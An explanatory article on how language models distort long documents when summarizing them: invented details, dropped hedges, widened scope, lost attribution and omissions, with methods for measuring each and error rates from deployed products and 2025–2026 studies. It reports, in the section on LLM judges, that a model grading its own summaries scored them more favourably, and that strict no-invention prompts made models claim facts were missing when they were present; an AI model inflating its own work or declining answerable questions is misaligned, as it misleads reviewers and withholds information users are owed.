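# Distortions introduced when language models summarize long documents and evidence

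## How a language model writes a summary, and what can go wrong

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes by predicting one word after another. People give these models research papers, court rulings, medical records and news reports that they have no time to read, and ask for a summary. The results usually read well, but they can be wrong in ways that researchers can count. A summary may add a detail that is not in the source, present a guess as a fact, apply a finding to cases the source did not cover, or leave out the one point its reader needed. These faults matter most in a crisis briefing, a short document for leaders who must make a decision within hours or days. It tells them what has happened, how certain that is, and what they could do.

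### From source text to summary

The program first cuts the source into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The source, the user's instructions and the summary must all fit within the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

The model then writes one token at a time. Before each new token, a mechanism called attention compares the current position with every earlier token, both in the source and in the summary so far. Each earlier token has a list of numbers attached to it, its "key", and the better that key matches a similar list for the current position, the more the token counts in the calculation. The calculation ends in a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The model adds one of them to the summary and starts again. For a source X and a summary made of tokens s₁ to sₙ, the probability of the whole summary is therefore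 a product:

p(summary | X) = p(s₁ | X) × p(s₂ | X, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | X, s₁ … sₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first depends on words the model has already written, so an early mistake affects everything after it. No step in the procedure compares a finished sentence with the source.

A setting called temperature affects which token the model chooses. The model divides each candidate token's raw score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most likely token more probable and a high one makes it less probable. Suppose that at temperature 1 the next word in a summary has a 60% chance of being "are" and a 40% chance of being "may". At temperature 0.5, the split becomes 69 to 31. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token, so it never writes "may" here.

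Researchers like greedy decoding (temperature 0) because it makes output close to repeatable, but it does not make output correct. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human-written summaries with those of five leading models of spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One quality they rated was faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports every statement in a summary. Lowering the temperature made almost no difference on a subset of 120 documents, where the human summary was rated more faithful in 68% of comparisons at temperature 0 and in 69% at both 0.3 and 0.7.

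When a source fits the context window, the model can process it in one pass. Attention compares every token with every other, so the work grows with the square of the length. *NexusSum* (2025), which describes a system for summarizing long stories, gives this growth as a main obstacle to scaling. Splitting a document into ten equal chunks cuts the work to about a tenth, and it also handles documents that exceed the window. *CourtPressGER* (2025), which pairs German court decisions with press releases, gave whole rulings to models with large windows. For smaller models, it split each ruling, summarized the chunks and merged the partial summaries. A model can instead update a running summary chunk by chunk, which keeps more detail but can lose coherence on large documents.

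Merging partial summaries can accumulate losses, because after the first round the model works from text that has already been condensed. The method in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) counters this by bringing back passages of the original at each merge, either beside the partial summaries or in place of them. Summarizing in a single pass doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. On research papers, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that human summaries were more faithful than model summaries, and that the gap, on a scale of 1 to 5, grew from 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers to 0.57 for the longest third.

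### One sentence, five bad summaries

This invented sentence could come from a situation report: "According to the provincial health office, 12 of the 40 wells it tested in the river district may be unsafe." It contains a number (12), a sample (40 wells in one district), an attribution (the health office) and a hedge ("may"). The hedge and the sample are both caveats, words that limit how sure or how broad a claim is. Each summary below distorts one part of the sentence.

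| Bad summary | Error |
|---|---|
| According to the provincial health office, 12 of the 40 wells it tested in the river district may be unsafe because of sewage. | Invented detail: the source gives no cause. This is an unsupported claim, also called a hallucination. |
| According to the provincial health office, 12 of the 40 wells it tested in the river district are unsafe. | Lost hedge: a possibility has become a fact. This is a certainty distortion. |
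| According to the provincial health office, 30% of the province's wells may be unsafe. | Widened scope: the share is right for the 40 tested wells, but nobody tested the rest. This is an overgeneralization. |
| Of 40 wells tested in the river district, 12 may be unsafe. | Lost attribution: the reader can no longer tell whose judgement this is, or weigh it against another agency's. |
| The provincial health office tested 40 wells in the river district. | Omission: the result of the tests is missing. |

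The first four errors make the summary claim more than the source does, even when the error is a deleted word, and a checker can catch them by comparing the summary with the source. A summary with the fifth error is almost useless even though every statement in it is true to the source.

That difference makes omissions much harder to catch. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and an altered copy side by side. Three models scored 86 to 99 out of 100 at finding inserted lines, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to name removed lines. The likely reason is that a missing line has no key for the attention mechanism to match. When placeholders, which summaries lack, marked the cuts, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

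Omissions are also common, at least in medicine, where researchers have counted them most carefully. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in those audits. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two physicians reviewed summaries of 25 hospital admissions and confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions in each, counting any omission that at least one of them accepted.

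Errors in summaries can be random or biased in one direction. If the source says 12 wells and a model sometimes writes 10 and sometimes 14, the mistakes scatter around the truth, and running the model twice will often expose them because the two answers disagree. But if 30 out of 100 summaries change "may be" to "are" and only 2 change "are" to "may be", nearly all the errors overstate certainty. A second run is likely to repeat the same mistake, so it offers little protection, and a reader who relies on dozens of such summaries ends up with an overly certain picture of the evidence. Measuring this bias requires recording the direction of each error, because a total of 32 errors doesn't show it.

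### Ways of measuring

The oldest way to evaluate summaries is to ask people. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested 787 candidates and kept the 167 whose scores tracked those of subject experts. Three of them rated each summary, with separate scores for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Agreement on faithfulness was between 0.72 and 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters scored the human summaries higher on faithfulness and informativeness, but those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher on coherence. Asking only which summary they preferred would have combined these judgments.

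Human labels are slow and expensive to produce, and some sentences are not clearly faithful or unfaithful. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) let annotators mark such sentences as ambiguous or as depending on knowledge from outside the document. People also miss errors. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted, whether omissions or false statements.

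To locate errors more finely, researchers split a summary into single claims and check each one. The score, called precision, is the share of claims that the original document supports. The well summary with the lost hedge contains four claims: the office is the source, it tested 40 wells, they lie in the river district, and 12 are unsafe. Three are supported, so precision is 75%. The summary that leaves out the result scores 100%, because omissions don't lower precision.

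Scores depend on how the text is split into claims, which another language model usually does. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted about 22 claims per article on average and Gemma-27b about 14, so two teams using different splitters can report different scores for the same text. Worse, the splitter can remove the caveat being tested. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) use the example of a sentence that gives France's population as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. Splitting it into the smallest possible facts yields "France has a population of 64.5 million", without the date or the exclusion. They keep such conditions attached to the core claim as separate labelled parts and score each part. *LOOMSUM* (2026) simply tells the splitter to preserve negation, attribution, uncertainty and hedging.

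Even when a summary is split perfectly into claims, checking each one separately misses false connections between them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took accurate summaries of novels and television episodes and rearranged the true events so that one seemed to cause another. They scored each checker by how likely it was to rank a good text above a bad one, so random guessing would score 50%. FActScore, a well-known claim-by-claim method, scored 50.5%. The best checker, GPT-4o mini grading the whole text at once, scored 64.2%. These models were small by today's standard, but the claim-by-claim failure is built into the method, because every individual claim was true.

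Anyone checking a summary must also decide what counts as support. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues checked news articles about research papers against the papers alone, the human-written articles scored 0.689 and the models' articles scored between 0.724 and 0.752. The human score rose when web evidence also counted, because the human writers had added correct background that was not in the papers. Checking only against the source is arguably right for a briefing, whose reader needs to know what the reports themselves established, but it can mark helpful explanations as unsupported.

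Entailment models can check summaries with less computation. They are smaller models trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and a typical metric compares each summary sentence with the source and averages the results. These metrics do poorly on summaries. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical-trial summaries, the best entailment score correlated at only 0.304 with human faithfulness ratings over 51 pairs, and the link was weakest for unsupported claims, the errors it is meant to catch. Long sources make the checks less reliable. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) found no single-pass check usable for summaries, because the program truncated the source and could cut the passage needed to detect the one altered fact in a bad summary. Checking sentences against chunks of the source helped but took roughly twenty times the computation.

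Larger models can do the grading themselves. A large language model (LLM) acting as a judge receives the source, the summary and instructions, and returns a score or a verdict. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested five LLM judges, which agreed with the human majority on which of two summaries was more faithful in 73% to 83% of pairs. But judges favour their own output. When GPT-5.4 helped grade its own summaries, its faithfulness deficit against human writers shrank from 0.34 to 0.23 points, so the researchers excluded self-grading from their main results. Judges' performance also varies by language. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the open model Qwen3-235B told faithful from unfaithful news summaries. With a plain instruction, the model averaged 70.1% over eight languages but only 54.7% in Amharic, where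 guessing would give 50%.

The judges are worst at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues, who work at Composo, a company that runs such judges, built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one clean note and one containing a single known error. Eight judge designs gave the lower score to the note with added or altered content in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50% to 63%. Asking eight times instead of once, or telling the judge to look for missing information, changed the results only slightly, as one would expect of a consistent bias. Having the model first list the facts in the consultation and then check each against the note helped more. One version of that method flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones, which is real progress but still leaves most omissions undetected.

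That repair is a form of the last method, recall of key facts. Someone lists the facts that a good summary should contain, and the score is the share of them that the summary includes. Suppose the key facts about the wells are that 40 were tested, all were in the river district, and 12 may be unsafe. The summary that omits the 12 possibly unsafe wells covers two of the three facts and scores 67%, which is too high because it leaves out the main result. *Beyond Precision* (2026) therefore proposes weighting facts by importance. If the result counts three times as much as each of the others, the score drops to 2 out of 5, or 40%.

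The result then depends on the list and the weights. Fox and colleagues found that two leading models, asked to grade the importance of the same clinical details, agreed barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 1 is full agreement). A written rubric raised agreement between graders to 0.66. Taking the list from an existing human summary is also risky, because all 98 clinician-written reference notes in their audit differed materially from the consultations they recorded. Recall also doesn't measure what a summary adds, and a lenient checker will accept "12 are unsafe" as covering "12 may be unsafe".

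Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, try to detect omissions without judging the summary's content. They change one fact in the source, for instance from "three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds", and recompute the probability of the unchanged summary with the product formula given earlier. The probability should fall if the summary contains the fact and change little if it omits the fact. On 80 pairs of summaries, the method distinguished omission from coverage with a score of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The best text-only check, an entailment model, scored 0.64. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also moved the probabilities, and correcting for that lowered the method's score to between 0.59 and 0.62.

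### Reading an odds ratio

Studies comparing the mistakes of models and human writers often report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. Suppose 40 of 100 model summaries state a broader conclusion than the source, as do 10 of 100 human summaries. The model's odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and the human odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 6. A ratio of 1 would mean the odds were equal.

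In this example the odds ratio is 6, but a model summary is four times as likely to widen the conclusion, since 40% is four times 10%. The two measures are nearly equal when the error is rare (4 in 100 against 1 in 100 gives an odds ratio of 4.1) and differ more as it becomes common. Statisticians use the odds ratio partly because the standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes produces it directly, and that regression lets them adjust for things like the length of the source. An odds ratio doesn't show how common the error is, so a large one can describe a mistake that appears in nearly half of all summaries or in one out of a thousand.

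## Claims the sources do not support

Some unsupported claims are much easier to catch than others. The simplest kind is an invented fact. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) examined the short summaries that Google places above its search results, with links to their sources. One summary stated that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, a ticket seller that none of the linked pages mentioned. The claim may be true, but a reader who followed the links would find nothing to support it.

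A wrong number is easier to catch than a wrong attribution because it usually contradicts a figure in the source, as when the health office reports 12 suspect wells and the summary gives 21. A wrong attribution can pass a quick check because the statement itself is in the source and only the speaker has changed. For example, a summary might attribute the health office's estimate to the water company.

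Errors that merge two events are even harder to spot. Another Google summary stated that the 2026 Academy Awards would end at about 10:30 p.m., but the linked page that gave this time was about the 2025 ceremony. A second page gave a typical running time of three and a half hours, and the researchers' checking program counted the claim as loosely supported.

An unsupported inference joins true statements with a link that the source doesn't make. For example, a report may record a flood on Monday and contaminated wells on Thursday, and a summary may state that the flood contaminated the wells. Checking only the flood and the contamination separately would miss this error. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models detect errors in summaries of novels, sorts errors into eight types, with separate ones for reversed logic, wrong timing and false causes.

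### Why fluent writing produces them

A language model predicts each word from both the source and patterns learned in training, and its output doesn't show which of the two a word came from. For example, a trial report might name a drug and give the results without explaining how the drug works. Other texts about the drug often do explain it, so the model may add an explanation to its summary. Models probably merge separate events for a similar reason. Reports on last year's ceremony and this year's share most of their vocabulary, and attention works by matching similar text, so details from one can end up in the summary of the other.

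Human writers also add outside material, but Liu and colleagues argue that people more often do it on purpose, to give context, while models more often fabricate it as they write. The researchers also found that the human advantage in accuracy was clearest for claims that required reasoning or synthesis, which a writer can't produce by simply rephrasing a sentence from the source.

Simplifying for lay readers may increase the risk of unsupported claims. *Faithful by Design* compared summaries of the same clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The patient summaries tended to do slightly worse on unsupported claims, which fits the idea that plain language needs more paraphrase and inference.

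### Is summarization solved?

In 2023 some researchers thought that summarization was nearly solved. According to Liu and colleagues, Pu, Gao and Wan found that readers preferred model summaries to human ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. Another 2023 study found model summaries more consistent with their sources than human summaries. A third had freelance writers produce new summaries of news articles and found them about equal to the models'.

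Liu and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* and attribute it partly to two practices described earlier: asking readers for a single overall preference and checking claims only against the source.

One study compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five collections: Chinese web novels, research papers rewritten as popular articles, groups of news articles about one event, recorded scientific talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For 1,820 documents, annotators ranked the human summary and the five model summaries, shown in random order, without knowing who or what had written each one. The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. When the five models served as judges, with none grading its own work, the range was 70% to 95%.

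The researchers then ran four claim-checking programs on all 11,499 documents, using both the source and web pages as evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' summaries, or very roughly 4 to 13 more supported claims in every hundred. The models did better on coherence, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 0.13 to 0.25 points above the human writers on a five-point scale. Readers who judge summaries by their coherence will therefore tend to trust the less accurate ones.

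The models may have seen the published human summaries in training, so 81 people wrote 120 new ones without AI tools. With the new summaries, the human lead in faithfulness and informativeness grew on every collection. On research papers, the faithfulness gap widened from 0.37 to 0.45 points.

The study's main test limits how far its result generalizes, because each model had one attempt, a cap of 1,024 tokens on the answer and no chance to revise. The researchers also tried revision on 120 documents. When each model reread the source, looked for mistakes in its draft and rewrote it, the human win rate on faithfulness fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. Asking for a list of the main claims and their evidence before writing brought it to 0.65. Both changes helped a little, but a system with several rounds of outside checking might do better.

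The four claim checkers are also less independent than they look, because GPT-5.4 split the summaries into claims and checked them in all four, and its own summaries were among those being scored. GPT-5.4 is known to prefer its own summaries, so any bias probably shrinks the human lead. The absolute scores are harder to trust than that lead. With only the source as evidence, the human summaries of EU laws scored 0.850 and the models' summaries scored 0.779 to 0.803. The EU's official summaries are unlikely to contain 15% unsupported claims, so some of that shortfall presumably comes from the checkers.

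The study shows that the best models of spring 2026 wrote less faithful summaries than careful people did. The people who wrote the new summaries had up to two hours for each one, and the original summaries came from editors, subject experts and paid annotators. The study therefore doesn't show whether a tired official with fifteen minutes would write a more faithful summary than GPT-5.4.

### Error rates in deployed products

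Win rates compare writers but don't measure how many errors a reader will meet. The largest recent count of such errors is by Xu and colleagues. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches on Google, and 7,583 of the searches produced an AI Overview, Google's AI-generated summary. A program built on the model Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into claims and compared 98,020 of those claims with the text of the linked pages.

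Of the claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0%, no linked page mentioned the fact. For 2.7%, a linked page contradicted the claim. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the cited page said the mission would only loop around it. For the remaining 1.4%, the linked pages contradicted each other.

Some of these errors may come from the measurement. The program couldn't read social media and video sites, which many overviews cite. If every doubtful claim in an overview with such links were supported there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had often changed by the time the program read them, so correct forecasts looked wrong. Two other features push the figure down. The total counts loosely supported claims, like the one about the Academy Awards, as supported, and the splitter missed about one fact in six. Health claims, where errors do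 the most harm, did best, with 94.8% supported.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the linked sites was largely unrelated to whether the claims matched them. An overview can misreport a good newspaper as easily as a poor one, so better sources alone would not fix the problem.

*Faithful by Design* cites an audit in which clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences of AI-written clinical text. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and classed 44% of those as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment. The paper's own test prompted GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data. Avoiding unsupported claims still scored lowest of six qualities, at 1.55 on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Accuracy of numbers was next lowest, at 2.29. One annotator scored only 51 outputs, so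 the test shows the main fault but can't provide an error rate.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. These assistants search for news articles and answer questions from them. Journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025). AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems such as missing or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

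An earlier BBC test, from February 2025, found significant issues in more than half of answers. The full report by the EBU and BBC describes some improvement since then but warns that its results, which cover many publishers, aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, which cover only one. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish readership-research organization repeated the later test and presented similar results in January 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026, but they describe the assistants of 2025 and include failures to find the right article as well as failures to summarize it.

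### From one claim to a whole summary

The broadcasters' 45% and Google's 11% look far apart partly because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of claims. A small error rate per claim becomes a large one per document. If each claim is right with probability p, and errors are independent, a summary with n claims is free of error with probability pⁿ. With 98% of claims right and 40 claims, that is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so more than half of such summaries contain at least one error.

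| Share of claims that are right | Error-free with 10 claims | With 40 claims | With 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | under 1% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

For 95% of 40-claim summaries to be free of error, a model could get only about one claim in 780 wrong. At the clinical audit's hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination.

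Treating errors as independent is a simplification. Google's overviews contained 12.9 claims on average, of which 89% had support. If errors were independent, about 22% of overviews of that length would be fully supported, but Xu and colleagues found 41.9%. Part of the difference comes from overviews varying in length, since short ones are more often fully supported. The rest suggests that errors cluster, and that a summary tends to make repeated errors if it has misread its source once or relies on a source that poorly matches the question. In 2.7% of overviews, fewer than half the claims had support.

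Because errors cluster, more summaries are error-free than the formula predicts, but finding one error is a reason to distrust the rest of that summary. The formula also treats all errors alike, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong end time for an awards show.

### Telling the model not to invent

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to make things up. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) measured the drawbacks of this instruction. They shortened Honoré de Balzac's novels to various lengths and inserted invented facts about the characters, so that a model could not answer from its training. Each model then answered 30 questions. Some asked for an inserted fact, some required an inference from the facts, and some had no answer in the text. The faithfulness score was the score on the last group, where the right response was to say that the text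 didn't contain the answer. A second version of the prompt also banned assumptions and ended with "Don't make it up."

With the ban, GPT-5-mini's faithfulness rose from 74% to 90%, but the model became more likely to answer that something was missing when it was there. Its score for reporting facts in the text fell from 96% to 90% across all lengths, and from 89% to 72% when the text filled its context window. At full length, correct inferences fell from 88% to 68%.

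Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the resulting high score "faithfulness masking", because a model that declined every question would score 100%. A summary can hide the same trade-off more thoroughly, since it leaves facts out without saying so, whereas the model in the quiz wrote "not mentioned". Suppose a draft makes 40 claims, of which 36 are supported, so its precision is 90%. Under a strict instruction, the model writes 20 claims, all supported, and precision rises to 100%. The new summary has four fewer errors but also 16 fewer supported claims.

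The effect of banning outside information on recall varied a great deal between models. The ban raised DeepSeek-v3.2's faithfulness from 87% to 91% and lowered its recall of facts by less than one point. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed on either measure. These were small, cheap models answering questions, and instructions look more effective in the evidence from larger models writing summaries. Liu and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a summary with a detailed prompt, which forbade outside information for four of their five collections. The detailed prompt lowered the human win rate from 0.74 to 0.68 on faithfulness and from 0.75 to 0.71 on informativeness, so the models improved on both. The prompt also contained other guidance, so the test can't isolate the effect of the ban.

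A revision test by Liu and colleagues suggests the same tradeoff in a milder form. Revised drafts became more faithful, but they gained less informativeness than drafts written from a list of claims. The team thinks the models dropped content they were unsure of. Anyone who adds a strict instruction should therefore measure recall of key facts as well as faithfulness, using documents as long as those the model will actually receive.

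### Citations and automatic checks

Citations show readers where to check a claim, which makes unsupported claims easier to expose but doesn't prevent them. Google presents the links in its overviews as a safeguard against hallucination, but the 11% error rate occurred in overviews with a median of eight links each. In the broadcasters' test, sourcing was the most common serious problem.

The benefit of links also depends on someone opening them. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Links are more useful in an office where someone is assigned to check them, provided each link leads to a specific passage rather than a long document.

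A reader who checks every link will still miss what the summary left out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of AI Overviews on medical questions, cites an audit in which the vast majority of answers about pregnancy and baby care omitted basic medical safeguards.

Automatic checking can cover every claim, and it works well on short factual text. When two annotators rechecked 100 verdicts from Xu and colleagues' program, they agreed with 98 and found the other two too lenient. But that program only had to find single facts in ordinary web pages.

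*LongNovel* set a harder task, which helps explain why trustworthy error rates for very long documents are scarce. It gave models a novel or part of one, about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long, along with a summary, and asked whether the summary was consistent with the text. Half of the 600 test summaries contained errors, which either occurred naturally in model-written summaries or were planted in human-written ones. Models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on good and bad summaries, where guessing gives 0.5. At 100,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.67, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 and DeepSeek-v4-flash scored 0.83. Some open models did no better than guessing, and one began writing new summaries instead of checking the ones it was given.

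A checker with a score of 0.83 can still raise many false alarms, which limits its practical use. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries contain an error, and the checker is right 83% of the time on good and bad summaries alike. It flags about 17 of the 20 bad summaries and about 14 of the 80 good ones, so nearly half its alarms are false. *LongNovel* lists typical causes of false alarms, such as treating a harmless rewording as an error or proposing a "correction" identical to the original sentence.

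Splitting the work into smaller checks doesn't reliably help, because a checker's errors compound across the pieces. *LongNovel* tested a method that matched short pieces of a summary with passages of the novel and passed the summary only if every piece passed. A checker that wrongly rejects 2% of sound pieces will reject 55% of sound summaries with 40 pieces. At 64,000 tokens, the method lowered DeepSeek-v3's score from 0.68 to about the level of guessing, while the score of the more accurate GPT-5.2 rose from 0.81 to 0.83. A vote among three strong models did no better than the best of them.

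Training a model for the task helped much more. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets), went from 0.48 to 0.76 at 100,000 tokens after training on similar examples. But *LongNovel* trained and tested the model on the same kind of text, so it is unknown whether the gain would carry over to situation reports or case files.

An automatic checker can fail to detect unsupported claims, the error that matters most. In *Faithful by Design*, the entailment score had practically no correlation (−0.058) with the human score for unsupported claims. The study also gave the models related research abstracts, and the entailment score rose by 0.0125. The rise was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that the summaries contained fewer unsupported claims, because the score doesn't track them. Until a checker has been validated on the kind of document in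 use, its flags can help a person decide where to look first, but someone still needs to check the claims a decision depends on against the source. They need to check the wording as well as the facts, because a sentence can get every name and number right and still leave out a qualification that made the claim true.

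## Tentative statements rewritten as certain

If a summary shortens "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", a doctor may start treatment at once instead of ordering another scan. The summary would still pass most factual checks because it names the right patient and disease. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, use cases like this to argue that certainty needs a separate test. They scored model-written clinical texts with BERTScore, a standard measure of how close two texts are in meaning. The average scores stayed between 82 and 86 out of 100, even where a model had kept the original level of certainty for only a third of the diagnoses it mentioned.

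### The words that disappear

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ways writers show how sure they are. They use hedges such as "may" and "could", verbs such as "suggest" and "appear" that don't commit them to the claim, and attributions such as "according to". Clinical notes use a wider range of cues. Du and colleagues collected about 90, including "likely", "cannot be excluded" and a bare question mark.

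Models don't always delete these words. They often replace them with stronger ones, as in these rewrites from the tests by Belem and colleagues:

| What the source conveys | Source | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| A possibility | Happiness about having a child "may be" strongest the first time | It "is" strongest the first time |
| An appearance | Peer influence "appears to" be a factor in prescribing antibiotics | Colleagues' opinions heavily influence prescribing |
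| An opinion | Participants "perceived" adverts to breach a rule | Participants "identified" adverts as violating it |
| A degree of proof | Studies "provide evidence" that a treatment can make wounds regrow | "Scientists have discovered" that it can |

The last two sources contain no "may" or "could", so a program that only counted hedges would miss both changes. Dropping a phrase such as "in this sample" is a related error, but it widens who or what a claim applies to and is covered in the next section.

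### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues define the certainty difference between a source text x and a model's rewrite y as

δ(x, y) = c(y) − c(x)

where c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. A positive δ means the rewrite sounds surer than the source. The certainty distortion rate, CD, is the share of pairs in which the difference is not zero:

CD = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (number of pairs)

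Suppose a model rewrites ten sentences, making three more certain and two less certain. CD is then 50% (30% upward and 20% downward), and the model raises certainty 1.5 times as often as it lowers it.

No instrument measures c directly. The researchers tried small classifiers trained to score certainty, but one scored a finding worded with "suggested" at 0.997 and a version worded with "strongly support" at 0.999. So they estimated δ by having GPT-5.4 mini compare the certainty of the two texts without knowing which was the source. The model chose from five answers, ranging from "clearly A" to "clearly B", and judged each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. The researchers used the weaker answer when the two agreed on direction but differed in strength, and recorded no change when the two gave opposite directions.

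129 people rated 240 of the same kind of pairs to check this judge. They agreed only weakly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, far below the agreement on faithfulness among Liu and colleagues' selected raters. People evidently perceive different amounts of doubt in the same sentence. GPT-5.4 mini's ratings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's ratings (1 means an identical ranking). The judge therefore matches the average reader at least as well as a typical annotator does, though neither matches closely.

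The judge also produces some false positives. In an early trial, the researchers gave a three-answer version of it 100 pairs of texts that were meant to sound equally certain. It rated the second text more certain in 9 pairs and less certain in 4. In the other 87, it called a tie or gave contradictory answers. A distortion rate of 12% or 13% on this measure may therefore be mostly noise, but the rates for science writing were several times higher.

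### Rewriting single sentences

The main test used 397 sentences stating findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed doubt. Five models paraphrased each scientific finding and also rewrote it as a New York Times journalist might. They paraphrased each X-ray sentence and also rewrote it in plain language for a patient. The prompts were short, like an ordinary user's. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the source.

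| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, plain language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

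Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on science but raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it on X-ray reports. Llama was balanced on science and lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-ray reports.

Some change in both directions is unavoidable, because tentative findings have more room to gain certainty and firm ones have more room to lose it. To allow for this, the researchers compared the 100 least certain scientific findings with the 100 most certain. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the tentative findings more certain, but the models made only 20% to 50% of the firm ones less certain. The models were therefore most likely to drop caveats from the findings that most needed them.

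These rates include slight changes, which are also the ones readers disagree about. Counting only pairs that the judge called clearly different lowers the rate for news rewriting from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. Four of the five models still made statements clearly more certain 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they made them clearly less certain. These results suggest that clear overstatement affects perhaps one news rewrite in ten or twenty, and that the much more common small shifts lean the same way.

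Shortening explains part of the effect, because cutting words tends to remove hedges. Shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty. But several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

Setting the temperature to 0 increased distortion on the science sentences by 9% to 20% across the models, and most of the additional changes made statements more certain. This is probably because the model always picks the most likely word at this setting, so a hedge that ranks second never appears. An office that uses temperature 0 to get repeatable summaries may therefore also find that they state claims with more certainty.

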